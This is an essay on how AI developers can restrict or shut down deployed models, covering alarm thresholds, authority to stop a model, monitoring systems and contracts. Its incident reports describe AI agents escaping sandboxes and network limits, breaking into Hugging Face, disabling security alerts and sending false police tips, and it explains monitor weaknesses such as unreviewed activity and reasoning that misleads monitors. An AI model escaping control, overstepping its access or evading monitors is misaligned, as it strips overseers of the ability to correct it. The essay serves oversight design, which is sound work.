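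Cutting the number of alarms also makes reviewers more reliable. Someone who reviewed 100 flags a day from the classifier alone would see a genuine one about every four months, on average. People who rarely see a genuine flag tend to stop looking carefully, a problem known as alert fatigue. However, adding the second check means missing one more dangerous conversation, for a total of about two in ten.

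The improvement depends heavily on the two checks making independent mistakes. Two classifiers trained on the same examples may both mistake a chemistry lecture for a weapons recipe. If the second check let through 10% of the false flags instead of 0.1%, staff would receive 10,000 of them a day. The second check should therefore use different evidence, such as the customer's history or the software the model has been operating.

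Counting flags by account is one way to do this. Suppose the 100 million conversations come from 10 million accounts, with ten each. If false flags fell at random, only about one innocent account a day would collect three or more. An account that held all ten dangerous conversations would almost certainly collect at least three. In practice, false flags are less random, since a toxicology student may ask suspicious-looking questions all week, but the count still helps reviewers decide which accounts to look at first.

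The same figures show which responses are safe to automate. If software withholds an answer whenever the classifier raises a flag, it needlessly refuses one in every thousand harmless conversations, which many customers would tolerate. If it closes the account instead, about 100,000 innocent customers lose access on the first day. Even after both checks, automatic bans would hit about 12 innocent customers for every guilty one. A short hold on the account while a person reviews it would be easier to defend.

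O'Brien and colleagues favour automatic action where a person would be too slow. Their two examples are a filter that stops the model from explaining how to design a new pathogen and a block on the theft of weights, both of which guard against harm that can't be undone. They would keep people involved in most other decisions, partly because it is sometimes better to watch an attacker for a while and learn who they are.

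An automatic response also has to work when its trigger fires. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model in training got around its network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic stop then failed, and engineers took another two and a half hours to halt the run by hand, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands*.

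### Matching the evidence to the step

A mild restriction needs less evidence than a severe one, and a simple calculation shows why. Let *p* be the probability that an alarm is genuine, *H* the harm that a restriction would prevent if it is, and *C* the harm that the restriction would cause if it is not. Acting is better than waiting when *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which means when

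*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

In the invented example, acting on the classifier's flag alone makes sense only if the action would prevent more than 11,000 times as much harm when the flag is right as it causes when the flag is wrong. After the second check, the required ratio falls to about 12. Withholding one answer about pathogens could easily meet the higher figure. Shutting down a model that hospitals rely on makes *C* very large, so a shutdown needs much better evidence.

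For each restriction, *H* should be the harm it would prevent beyond what the next milder step would prevent. If a planner instead enters the full harm of a catastrophe, comparing shutdown only with doing nothing, millions of deaths would outweigh almost any inconvenience, and the developer would shut the model down every day. If holding one account for an hour prevents nearly all the harm while staff investigate, shutdown adds little, so its *H* is small. If the dangerous material is already spreading or nobody knows which accounts to hold, *H* may be large, and shutdown becomes easier to justify. Nobody will know these numbers precisely, but a developer can estimate them well enough to rank its restrictions.

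A severity scale lets staff apply this reasoning quickly. In the sample below, each level has one step for credible suspicion and a stronger one for confirmed danger. The threshold for the top level comes from OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the framework covers foreseeable events that could cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in property damage in a single incident. The rest of the scale is illustrative.

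| Level | Harm done or plausible | Example | On credible suspicion | Once confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Minor | Offence or inconvenience that is easy to put right | The model insults a few customers | Record it and look for more cases | Correct the instructions or the next update |
| 2. Serious | Lasting harm to a person or an organisation | A customer uses the model to break into a company | Hold the account | Close the account and update the classifier |
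| 3. Severe | Harm to many people or to an essential service | A jailbreak that works on most weapons questions is circulating | Block more borderline requests | Turn off the feature or serve only the allowlist |
| 4. Catastrophic | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage | Someone appears to have a working pathogen design | Turn off the feature or serve only the allowlist | Return to a safe older model or withdraw the model |

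The top level begins far below the several million deaths that O'Brien and colleagues mean by catastrophe. A developer that reserved its strongest measures for harm that large could treat an attack that killed a thousand people as routine. The scale rates plausible harm as well as actual harm, so a near-miss, an event that could foreseeably have become an incident, gets the attention that its possible outcome deserves.

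No list of triggers will cover every danger. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want staff to be able to order a correction even when no listed threshold has been met. They recommend training staff to respond to unfamiliar behaviour. The training would cover general levels of severity, temporary restrictions during an investigation, and when to involve senior people.

A catch-all trigger might read: "If two members of the response team cannot explain a behaviour within four hours, and can describe a plausible way for it to cause severe harm, they call a meeting and apply the mildest restriction that would contain it." Without a time limit, unexplained behaviour tends to stay under investigation. A similar rule with a lower threshold for harm might also have given OpenAI's testers a way to act on their feeling that the flattering model was slightly off.

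In September 2026, OpenAI introduced an internal process for reporting safety issues (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Any employee can now flag a suspected incident for review by the safety and alignment teams, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. These reports are a useful source for a catch-all trigger. The deadlines Asianet Newsable gives are for publishing a case, but a deployment plan also needs a deadline for deciding whether to restrict the model.

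The loss of an indicator should also be a trigger. In one case OpenAI disclosed, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and the agent took this to include monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts. On a dashboard that shows only alarms, a broken monitor looks the same as a working one that has detected nothing. Developers can avoid this by having monitors send a regular signal that they are working and alerting staff when the signal stops.

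### What developers disclosed about their monitoring in 2026

Google DeepMind has proposed three measures of monitoring: how much activity it covers, how well it detects bad behaviour and how quickly someone responds. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) compares what the three companies had disclosed by 30 October. Most of the disclosures concern agents used inside the companies, so they give little indication of how well the companies monitor their customers.

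OpenAI has published the most detail. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system with four layers of automated review, followed by a human response. It follows the same logic as the invented example, with cheap checks on a great deal of activity and expensive checks on what remains:

1. Small classifiers called probes read the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it works. OpenAI sets them to catch as much as possible and accepts many false alarms.
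2. Another AI model reads the agent's recent conversation, written reasoning and use of tools.
3. An investigating agent reconstructs the case and can run code to examine the evidence.
4. For sensitive work, an automated investigation compares the transcript with network records before deciding whether to alert a person.

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains that OpenAI also sends the second layer a random 5% of the activity that the probes did not flag. This lets a developer estimate how much its first check misses. If the second layer found three real problems in the sample, the probes would have missed about 60 in total. Other developers could copy the practice with few extra resources. Without it, a low number of flags may only mean that the classifier misses many problems.

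OpenAI monitors all evaluations, environments with tools and runs of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) that involve models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, its flagship from September 2026. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that the monitoring also covers all internal use of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and most work by somewhat less capable models. This coverage is much wider than before. The Hugging Face attack began in cybersecurity evaluations where OpenAI had not turned on its monitors for such behaviour.

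When OpenAI replayed the recorded attack with its current monitors running, the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their isolated test environment. This was more than 30 hours before the point when the agents in the original attack broke into Hugging Face's systems. Nobody outside the company has published a check of this result, and OpenAI knew what the attack looked like when it rebuilt the system. The incident of 20 September is stronger evidence because the monitors caught something as it happened.

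Monitoring is of limited use if nobody responds to the alerts. Diario TI reports that, outside frontier training, OpenAI's alerts reach human responders only during working hours, and that the company has switched them off for internal Codex use. An alert triggered overnight may therefore go unread until working hours resume.

METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, tested an earlier version of the system in July and August 2026. They found that about 10% of the Codex activity that OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July. An agent could also postpone review indefinitely by never handing control back to the user. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the faults they found. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI is moving towards reviewing frontier training and internal Codex use at least every 30 minutes.

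Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes a slower system that reviews transcripts of internal use afterward. For some activity, the system reviews only a random 0.2% of transcripts, and according to Diario TI, this activity included the incidents in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. At this rate, a model would have to misbehave in about 350 transcripts before the sample was more likely than not to include one of them.

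METR also reviewed Anthropic's risk report and found that human review lagged by days. It judged the risk low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards. In one case, a Claude model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and Anthropic did not notice until 28 September, 72 days later. If this had happened on a customer's account with a 30-day retention rule, the conversation would have expired by then.

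Google DeepMind tried a prototype system on about a million tasks by programming agents. The company says that most of the events the system flagged reflected misunderstandings or excessive zeal rather than hostile intent. A severity scale should still rate these events by their effects, since an overzealous agent can do as much damage as a hostile one, for example by deleting a database. Diario TI found no published outside review of the system.

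OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, lists this monitoring alongside three other defences: training models to behave as intended, isolating them, and blocking dangerous actions. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary, describes changes made since the summer. OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, through a control built into the systems that run its models. Individual research teams no longer have to build their own. This addresses the failure of 20 September, after which OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. The 35 seconds do not include the time needed to notice and confirm a problem.

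*Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article based on unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had taken problematic steps. The incidents ranged from bypassed safeguards to hijacked websites, and included failed attempts. Some came from tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and most were not known to have caused harm outside the companies.

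Companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, so even a low rate of misbehaviour produces many cases. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs of a test it could not otherwise complete. At that rate, 200,000 runs would produce 3,000 attempts.

Counts also depend on what people decide to include. ITPro reports that California's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI, alleges 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A total count would make a poor trigger because it also rises whenever a company runs more tests or improves its monitors. Better triggers would be the rate of escape attempts in a fixed test and the number of confirmed cases at each level of severity.

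### Written reasoning as a weakening signal

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and all three companies' monitors rely heavily on this text. It can reveal a plan before the model carries it out. It can also show whether the model made a mistake or tried to deceive, which is hard to tell from actions alone.

According to Diario TI, OpenAI says that models such as Astra have gained more control over what their reasoning reveals, and Google DeepMind says that reading a model's reasoning will no longer be enough if models learn to hide their intentions. More control does not prove that a model is concealing anything, but it makes clean-looking reasoning weaker evidence of safety. Developers can also weaken this evidence by penalising a model in training whenever a monitor flags its reasoning, because the model may learn to write reasoning that passes the monitor while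 behaving as before. Anthropic says it does not train its models against the monitor that looks for cheating in its training data.

METR found a different weakness in an incident involving Anthropic's Mythos 5. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the reasoning, and about 50% when it could not. The monitor apparently accepted a justification given in the reasoning. The incident shows that written reasoning can mislead a monitor even if the model hides nothing. But this is only one incident, and a monitor that sees only actions might raise far more false alarms on ordinary work.

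A developer could run the monitor with and without the model's reasoning, and send a case to a person when the two results differ sharply. It should also base at least one trigger for each severe threat on evidence that the model does not write, such as network records or changes to files.

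## Deciding in advance who may restrict or stop a model

A trigger is useful only if someone has the authority to act when it fires. Developers can assign these decision rights in advance by writing down who may order each correction and who may lift it. O'Brien and colleagues report that Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, credited preparation with cutting the red tape around repairs after users complained about the company's new Bing chatbot in 2023.

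O'Brien and colleagues want decision rights to ensure that corrections happen when, and only when, they are needed. They ask developers to consider how much to automate, how widely to share authority among staff, and how strictly everyone must follow the procedure, but they do not recommend a particular division of authority.

### What software may stop without asking

A nuclear power plant's protection system shuts the reactor down when sensors give abnormal readings, without waiting for an operator. Financial exchanges use circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices fall by a set amount. O'Brien and colleagues point to both as ways of handling failures that happen too fast for people to respond. In 2012, faulty trading software cost the US firm Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour. At that average rate, a manager who took 20 minutes to order a halt would have allowed more than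 $140 million in losses.

AI developers can copy the speed of these devices but have worse measurements to act on. Engineers know the safe range for a reactor's temperature, and an exchange knows the current price. A developer often has only a classifier's estimate of what a customer intends, and most of the classifier's alarms are false.

Stopping an AI model is also less safe than shutting down a reactor or halting trading. Engineers design reactors to be shut down, and other power stations can usually cover the loss. Traders can wait for a market to reopen, but a hospital that has built a model into its work may not be able to wait. Withdrawing a model affects every customer at once, while a reactor trip affects one reactor. Stopping the model also does not recall answers it has already sent.

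People can also set off an automatic stop on purpose. If a developer suspends its service whenever users mark too many answers as unsatisfactory, a competitor with enough accounts could take the service down by marking good answers as bad. For these reasons, automatic action suits narrow steps that staff can quickly undo, such as withholding an answer or putting an account on hold.

OpenAI's 35-second stop for research models runs through a central service called Control Room. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that this service gives each research job an ID. Whenever the job needs output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room that the job may continue. Once a monitor has ended the job, the software refuses any further requests from that job.

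If Control Room breaks down, the software refuses every request, a design known as failing closed. This makes sense for research, where a needless stop mainly wastes time and computing. With a model that customers rely on, every fault in the safety system would cause an outage. A developer could instead keep serving allowlisted customers for an hour while engineers repair the fault, and fail closed for everyone else.

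A timer is a compromise between automatic action and human judgement. For example, a developer could require staff to halt a flagged process unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Staff would then not have to prove there is a danger before stopping the process.

Staff would also have to know when the rule applied, and a faster switch would not have settled that in OpenAI's case. OpenAI said the failure of its automatic stop on 20 September led to "confusion" about whether to end the training run, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

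### Sharing the authority to stop

Toyota gave every worker on its production line access to the Andon cord, which pauses the line. A worker who notices a defect can pull the cord immediately instead of letting more faulty cars through while looking for a manager. O'Brien and colleagues describe how Amazon adopted the idea in customer service, where support agents can flag a product or remove it from sale after reports of defects.

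An AI developer could use a similar arrangement to let staff act on problems that no monitor measures. But when an engineer stops a widely used model, most of the disruption falls on people outside the company, whereas a factory that stops a production line mainly loses some of its own output. The suspected fault in the model may also take days to confirm.

Amazon's version is a better guide because a support agent can take one product off sale without closing the rest of the shop. An AI developer could let any employee put a suspicious account on hold, with an analyst reviewing the hold within an hour. Only people who can see the effect on all customers would be able to impose broader restrictions.

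Some US lawmakers want to let the federal government stop a model. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, describes two competing bills. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, the Homeland Security secretary could order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system. Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would leave companies in control of shutdowns.

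Whoever gives the order needs a way to carry it out. Large models run in data centres around the world, and the developer may not control all of them. A plan should therefore list every place where the model runs, along with someone at each who can stop it at any hour.

### A shutdown while the executives sleep

In the third scenario by O'Brien and colleagues, a model takes over other users' requests to gain computing power, and the outcome depends on a decision by the night shift. A week after the model's public release, about 15% of its answers between one and two in the morning are unrelated to what users asked, and the share rises to about 30% over the next hour.

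An automatic rule cuts off all but a few essential customers when users mark 3% of answers as unsatisfactory. Only about one in ten of the unrelated answers reaches a person who could mark it, because customers' software handles the rest. If the company counts complaints as a share of all answers, the rule would not take effect until about 30% of answers are wrong. That would happen at around three in the morning, after two hours of serious malfunction.

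By five, the security team has studied the unrelated answers that the essential customers are still receiving and wrongly concluded that someone has hacked the service. The chief information security officer and the chief executive are asleep. The shift lead checks the playbook and decides that an emergency shutdown needs no further approval, given the risk, the scale of the problem and the uncertainty about its cause. The team also alerts its contacts in government and at the companies that supply its computing power.

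The shutdown was right even though the team had misjudged the cause. A playbook should therefore let the shift lead restrict or stop the model based on visible effects, such as the share of wrong answers, without first identifying the cause. It should also set a deadline for the analysis, because in the scenario essential customers stay connected to a model that nobody understands until the analysis is finished.

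### What a delay costs

In a hypothetical example, an alarm has a 5% chance of being real. A real incident does $20 million of harm an hour, and suspending the model costs $0.5 million an hour. The expected harm of leaving the model running is 5% of $20 million, or $1 million an hour. Suspension costs half as much, so it is worthwhile even though the alarm is probably false. Suspension would break even if the chance of a real incident were 2.5%.

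Suppose the executives take six hours to convene, while a delegate can act in 20 minutes. The expected harm before anyone acts is $6 million if the company waits for the executives and about $0.33 million if the delegate decides. But the delegate also suspends the model for longer, and a fair comparison has to include the cost of the extra downtime.

| Who acts | Expected harm before suspension | Cost of suspension in the first six hours | Total |
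|---|---|---|---|
| Executives, after six hours | $6 million | None | $6 million |
| Delegate, after 20 minutes | $0.33 million | $2.83 million | $3.17 million |

The delegate saves about $2.8 million per alarm, or $0.5 million for each hour of delay avoided. The saving comes entirely from speed, so an on-call executive who always answered within 20 minutes would save just as much. If the executives could meet within one hour, delegation would save only about $0.33 million per alarm.

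The calculation assumes that harm builds up at a steady rate, that suspension stops all of it, and that the delegate and the executives would make the same decision. It also assumes that nobody learns anything while waiting, which is unlikely because staff would be investigating. The result depends heavily on the probability that the incident is genuine, which nobody can measure well. If it were 1%, the expected harm would be only $0.2 million an hour, and suspension would cost more than it saved.

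The sum is misleading when the harm is irreversible, because an hourly rate suits damage that ends when the model stops, such as a continuing fraud. A user who has received a working pathogen design still has it after the model is suspended, so a delegate who acts after 20 minutes may prevent no more harm than the executives would by acting later. The harm avoided in many smaller incidents also cannot make up for a pandemic. For irreversible harm, the developer needs an automatic block on the dangerous answer. It should also let staff suspend the wider feature at a much lower probability of harm than the sum suggests.

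### A sample division of authority

O'Brien and colleagues want plans to cover how staff pass information to executives, when people may act without an automatic trigger, and who takes over when senior people are unavailable. The table below shows one possible way to meet these requirements. Each deadline runs from the moment staff judge an alarm credible.

| Correction | Who may order it | Who decides if they don't answer | Deadline | Who may lift it |
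|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold an answer or hold an account | Software; any employee may hold an account | The analyst on shift | Immediate, with review of holds within an hour | An analyst |
| Close an account or block more borderline requests | The analyst on shift | A second analyst | 30 minutes | The shift lead |
| Turn off a feature or serve only the allowlist | The shift lead | The deputy shift lead | 20 minutes | The heads of security and safety together |
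| Withdraw the model from all customers | The chief information security officer | The head of safety, then the shift lead | 20 minutes | The chief executive and a board committee together |
| Delete the model | The chief executive and a board committee together | Nobody | None | Nobody, because deletion is permanent |

If no one decides by the deadline, the restriction takes effect, unless it is a withdrawal or deletion. The shift lead must decide on a withdrawal by the deadline and record the reasons, and may order one only if the plausible harm is catastrophic or narrower restrictions have failed, as they did in the night-shift scenario. A deputy needs a working login and practice with the controls, and should not be on the same flight as the person they replace.

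The table makes restrictions harder to lift than to impose because lifting one too soon exposes people to a danger the company already knows about, while a needless restriction usually interrupts service for some hours. O'Brien and colleagues describe a similar asymmetry in the COVID-19 vaccine trials. When a participant fell ill, either the company or an independent safety board could call for a pause. The board then investigated and made a recommendation, which regulators reviewed. Before AstraZeneca could resume one of its trials, regulators in five countries had to agree.

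A strict rule for lifting restrictions can make staff reluctant to impose them. A shift lead who knows that an outage will last until a board committee meets is likely to wait for more evidence. The developer can reduce this reluctance with a quick way to clear false alarms. Two senior staff members who did not order the restriction could lift it once they agreed in writing that there had been no danger. The stricter rule would then apply only to dangers that staff had confirmed or could not rule out.

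### Needless outages and abuse

Delegation will cause needless outages. In the invented example, 19 of every 20 alarms are false. If staff need two hours to recognise a false alarm, a delegate who acts after 20 minutes suspends the model for an hour and 40 minutes each time, at a cost of about $0.8 million. Nineteen such outages cost about $16 million, but in the one genuine incident, acting after 20 minutes instead of six hours prevents about $113 million of harm.

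Delegation does much better on these figures, but they leave out reactions to repeated outages. Customers may move to a competitor, and executives may take the authority back. If serving only the allowlist would contain most of the harm, the delegate should start there and withdraw the model fully only if that fails.

Someone could also abuse this authority. An employee might shut a model down to protest a management decision or to profit from a fall in the share price. An attacker who stole a shift lead's login could cut off every customer. The developer can guard against this by requiring a second person to confirm a withdrawal, but this could delay an urgent withdrawal if that person is asleep. The developer could instead alert several people at once and let the withdrawal take effect after ten minutes if nobody objects. An attacker could still succeed if nobody responded in time, but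 several people would have had the chance to notice.

The delegate may also be too cautious to restrict the model. An employee whose decision could cost the company millions of dollars has a strong personal reason to wait for a manager. The company can help by promising in writing not to punish decisions made in good faith. A timer also helps, because the restriction then takes effect by default and the delegate has to justify keeping the model running.

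The case for delegation is strong for restrictions that staff can reverse within minutes. It is weaker for withdrawing a model that hospitals or emergency services rely on, since a needless outage could cause deaths. The developer should agree on a fallback with those customers before letting night-shift staff withdraw the model.

### Whether the procedure binds the people in charge

A delegate's authority means little if an executive can informally cancel the delegate's orders. O'Brien and colleagues suggest building some responses into software and backing others with public commitments or penalties. It would also help to require executives who disagree with a restriction to use the normal procedure for lifting it, with the same co-signatories, and to explain the decision to the board.

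OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 is some evidence of how well a company follows its own rules. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company's Preparedness Framework committed it to pausing development when a model reached the "Critical" risk threshold. The company paused some of its development for two weeks, its first pause over safety concerns. It acted on what OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) calls "preliminary evidence" that its Astra model might have reached the threshold for cybersecurity.

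The written commitment was looser than Fortune's description suggests. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks while the company develops such a model. This leaves room for judgement about which safeguards are sufficient and whether a pause is necessary. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the 2025 version also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, as long as overall risk does not increase.

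Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the pause and a rewrite of the framework on the same day. The company may have had good reasons for the update, but it was changing a rule while that rule applied to one of its models. A deployment plan could prevent this by delaying any change that weakens the rules until the current incident has ended. The August pause was also an easier test than withdrawing a model would be, because it affected training and did not interrupt service for paying customers.

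### What the companies have published

OpenAI has published more about who approves a release than about who may restrict a model afterwards. Under its 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards and management makes the final decision, according to The Decoder. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) said the board's Safety and Security Committee can delay a major release until the company has resolved safety concerns. In November 2026, OpenAI added that models must pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and again before release to customers. It said the advisory group "may" review these decisions but did not specify when it must.

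OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* comes closer to addressing live models. It describes an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, which sets out how staff judge severity and notify internal teams. Response teams then investigate and, if necessary, "mitigate and contain incidents". But the framework does not state who may restrict or withdraw a live model, who their deputies are, or how quickly they must decide. It does list seven people or groups, including the general counsel, who may propose changes to the framework itself. The full response plan, which the framework only summarizes, may name the people who can stop a model.

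METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of 12 developers as of December 2025. It found that the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI included conditions for halting deployment plans, and that all of these except xAI's also included conditions for halting development. All five policies included some form of accountability. Anthropic has since replaced the version METR examined, dropping its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards.

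These conditions mainly concern what a company will do if a dangerous ability appears before its safeguards are ready. They do not specify who could order a withdrawal outside working hours. METR compared nine elements of the policies, but authority over a model already in use was not one of them, so a policy could contain all nine without specifying who has that authority.

The passages that METR quotes on dangerous capabilities are similarly vague about who acts. Anthropic and Google DeepMind define capability levels that call for stronger protections. Meta says "we will stop development" if a model reaches its critical threshold and the company cannot reduce the risk. xAI refers to procedures that it "may utilize". Amazon is more specific and makes the development team responsible for applying safeguards, but a team that built a model may be reluctant to restrict it.

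A developer could publish job titles, deadlines and the rule for lifting restrictions while keeping names and phone numbers private. Outsiders could then check whether the company had followed its own procedure. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish, so stating in the framework who may restrict or stop a model would make that assignment legally binding.

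## Making a correction affordable and a commitment binding

A shift lead with clear authority to suspend a model may still hesitate, because the company bears most of the losses from a suspension while people outside it get most of the benefit. O'Brien and colleagues list reputational, financial and legal risks among the reasons a developer may hold back, along with pressure from customers, shareholders and possibly regulators.

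### What a correction costs the company

A developer that charges by usage loses a model's revenue as soon as it suspends the model. Customers whose software breaks may claim compensation or move to a competitor, and some won't come back. Investors may also object. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 and reached a value of $2 trillion on its first day of trading, before falling to about $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

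These costs can distort the decision. In the earlier example of a doubtful alarm, each hour of suspension cost $0.5 million and prevented $1 million of expected harm. But suppose the company bears the whole cost of suspension and expects to pay for only 10% of the harm, perhaps because most victims could never trace it to the model. Leaving the model running then costs the company only $0.1 million an hour.

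| Situation | Company's cost of suspending, per hour | Harm it expects to pay for if it doesn't, per hour | Cheaper choice for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preparation; company pays for 10% of harm | $0.5 million | $0.1 million | Keep running |
| A fallback saves 60% of the cost | $0.2 million | $0.1 million | Keep running |
| Company pays for 30% of harm | $0.5 million | $0.3 million | Keep running |
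| Both changes | $0.2 million | $0.3 million | Suspend |

In this example, neither cheaper corrections nor greater liability is enough alone. The figures are invented, but a developer can fill in the same table with its own.

Competitors that keep selling their models make a withdrawal more costly for the developer, and they can also reduce its benefit. If a competitor's model gives the same dangerous help, people who want that help will switch to it, and the withdrawal will prevent little harm. The withdrawal still works, whatever competitors do, if no other model has the fault. A developer should therefore check whether other models share a fault before using competition as a reason to wait.

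When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT's menu, and many users protested. Some had built their work around GPT-4o, while others missed its warmth and said they had lost a companion. Within about a day, chief executive Sam Altman promised to restore GPT-4o for paying subscribers, and the company did so within days.

OpenAI made the change to simplify its product, so the episode does not show how users would respond to a safety warning. It also shows little about business software, because GPT-4o remained available through the API. The people who protested may have been a small minority. When OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice, it said only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

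Still, a vocal group got OpenAI to reverse itself quickly, even though the company had offered them a model it considered better. The model they wanted back was the one whose flattering update OpenAI had withdrawn in April, and some users valued it for its warmth. A developer that restricts a model for encouraging emotional dependence should expect the most dependent users to object most strongly. It can prepare by writing the explanation in advance, keeping users' saved conversations available, and offering support to people in distress. It should also apply its normal rule for lifting restrictions, so that complaints alone cannot restore a dangerous model.

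### Fallbacks and allowlists

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that contracts require customers to have a fallback plan, especially where an interruption could endanger people. The fallback might be an older model, ordinary software or human staff.

Each kind of fallback can fail. An older model may have the same fault. Another developer's model may be overloaded when thousands of customers switch to it at once, so a customer may need to reserve capacity. Human staff lose practice if a model has done their work for a year, and the employer may have cut their numbers.

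An ambulance service might use a model to sort 300 calls an hour. If each dispatcher can sort 20 an hour, the service needs 15 dispatchers to replace the model. If only six are on duty, they can handle 120 calls an hour, and the service must decide in advance which calls they take first and work out how quickly it can bring in more people. A written promise to "revert to manual operation" would hide this shortage. The service could find it by switching the model off for an hour at a quiet time, with extra staff present.

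O'Brien and colleagues suggest that in some areas, such as the decision to launch a nuclear weapon, limiting the role of AI from the start could be safer than relying on a fallback.

An allowlist gives customers who have no fallback ready more time to prepare one. Developers will be tempted to fill it with their largest customers, which would leave more people exposed to the fault and more accounts for an attacker to steal. A better rule would admit a customer only if an interruption could cause serious injury or disrupt an essential service, and only for the functions that prevent such harm. A hospital might keep the tool that summarises emergency records but lose the one that drafts its newsletters. Each place on the list could expire after a year unless the customer shows that it is working on a fallback.

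### Contracts that permit a restriction

Contracts with business customers often guarantee that a service will be available for a stated share of the month. A 99.9% guarantee allows about 43 minutes of interruption in 30 days. A two-hour safety suspension would break it, and the developer would owe whatever credits or refunds the contract sets. The usual exception for events beyond a supplier's control may not apply, because the developer chose to suspend the service.

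O'Brien and colleagues propose a contract clause that protects developers when they make deployment corrections. They do not draft one, but it might read:

> The developer may restrict or suspend the service if it reasonably believes that continued use could cause serious harm. It will use the narrowest restriction likely to work, explain its reasons within 24 hours if it is safe to do so, and review the restriction at least weekly.

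The words "reasonably believes" let staff act on a credible suspicion without first proving that the model is dangerous. They also give a customer some protection if the developer invents a safety reason for a commercial decision.

Customers will resist a clause that places every loss on them. The developer could exclude the first 72 hours of a safety suspension from its uptime guarantee and pay credits after that. It could also refund prepaid fees and let customers leave without penalty after 30 days. These terms limit what the developer pays for acting quickly but still give it a reason to fix the problem. Customers also need similar terms in their contracts with their own clients, because a company that has promised uninterrupted service will still press the developer to switch the model back on.

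Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, a designated officer reviews major contracts, including deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy. This review could catch unsuitable contracts before Anthropic signs them. Other developers could ask a similar officer to reject any contract that would prevent them from restricting a model in an emergency.

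### What partners and cloud hosts can see and switch off

A developer may depend on another company to carry out its correction. In 2025, for instance, Amazon told customers of Bedrock, the service through which it sells access to Claude and other models, that the models' developers could not see customers' prompts or the models' answers. This protects customers' privacy, but it means the developers rely on Amazon to notice misuse and block the account responsible.

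What a host can do depends on the arrangement:

| Arrangement | What the host can usually see | What it usually can't see | What it can switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| It rents machines to the developer | The number and type of chips, hours of use, and volume of network traffic | Individual users and their prompts | Machines, storage or network connections |
| It sells the model through its own service | Its customers' accounts and usage, and their conversations if its systems and contracts allow | The customers' own users, unless the customers identify them | One account, one feature or the whole model |
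| It rents machines to someone who runs a copied model | The account, the payment details and the use of chips | Which model is running | The account and its machines, once someone identifies them |

A company that controls the machines could in principle inspect more than this, but contracts and encryption often prevent it. Some chips can encrypt data so that even their owner cannot read it. Even then, the company can stop the model by cutting the power.

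Switching off rented machines is crude because it affects everyone they serve. O'Brien and colleagues also note that a developer may need the host's help to inspect a model's internal activity while it produces an answer, which requires suitable technical systems and data-sharing agreements. The developer should settle those agreements before release, because lawyers are unlikely to finish negotiating them during an incident.

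An agreement with a partner that holds the weights should state how many minutes the partner has to apply a restriction and which records it must keep. It should also require the partner to remove every copy from service, including backups and test systems. The developer could send a harmless test order each quarter and time the result. If a partner takes six hours, its customers can use the model without the restriction for that long, even if the developer meets its own 20-minute deadline.

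### Published commitments and Anthropic's pause pledge

Publishing a commitment can make it more embarrassing for a company to back out, but the company can usually change the commitment. Anthropic said in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models outpaced its safety procedures, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

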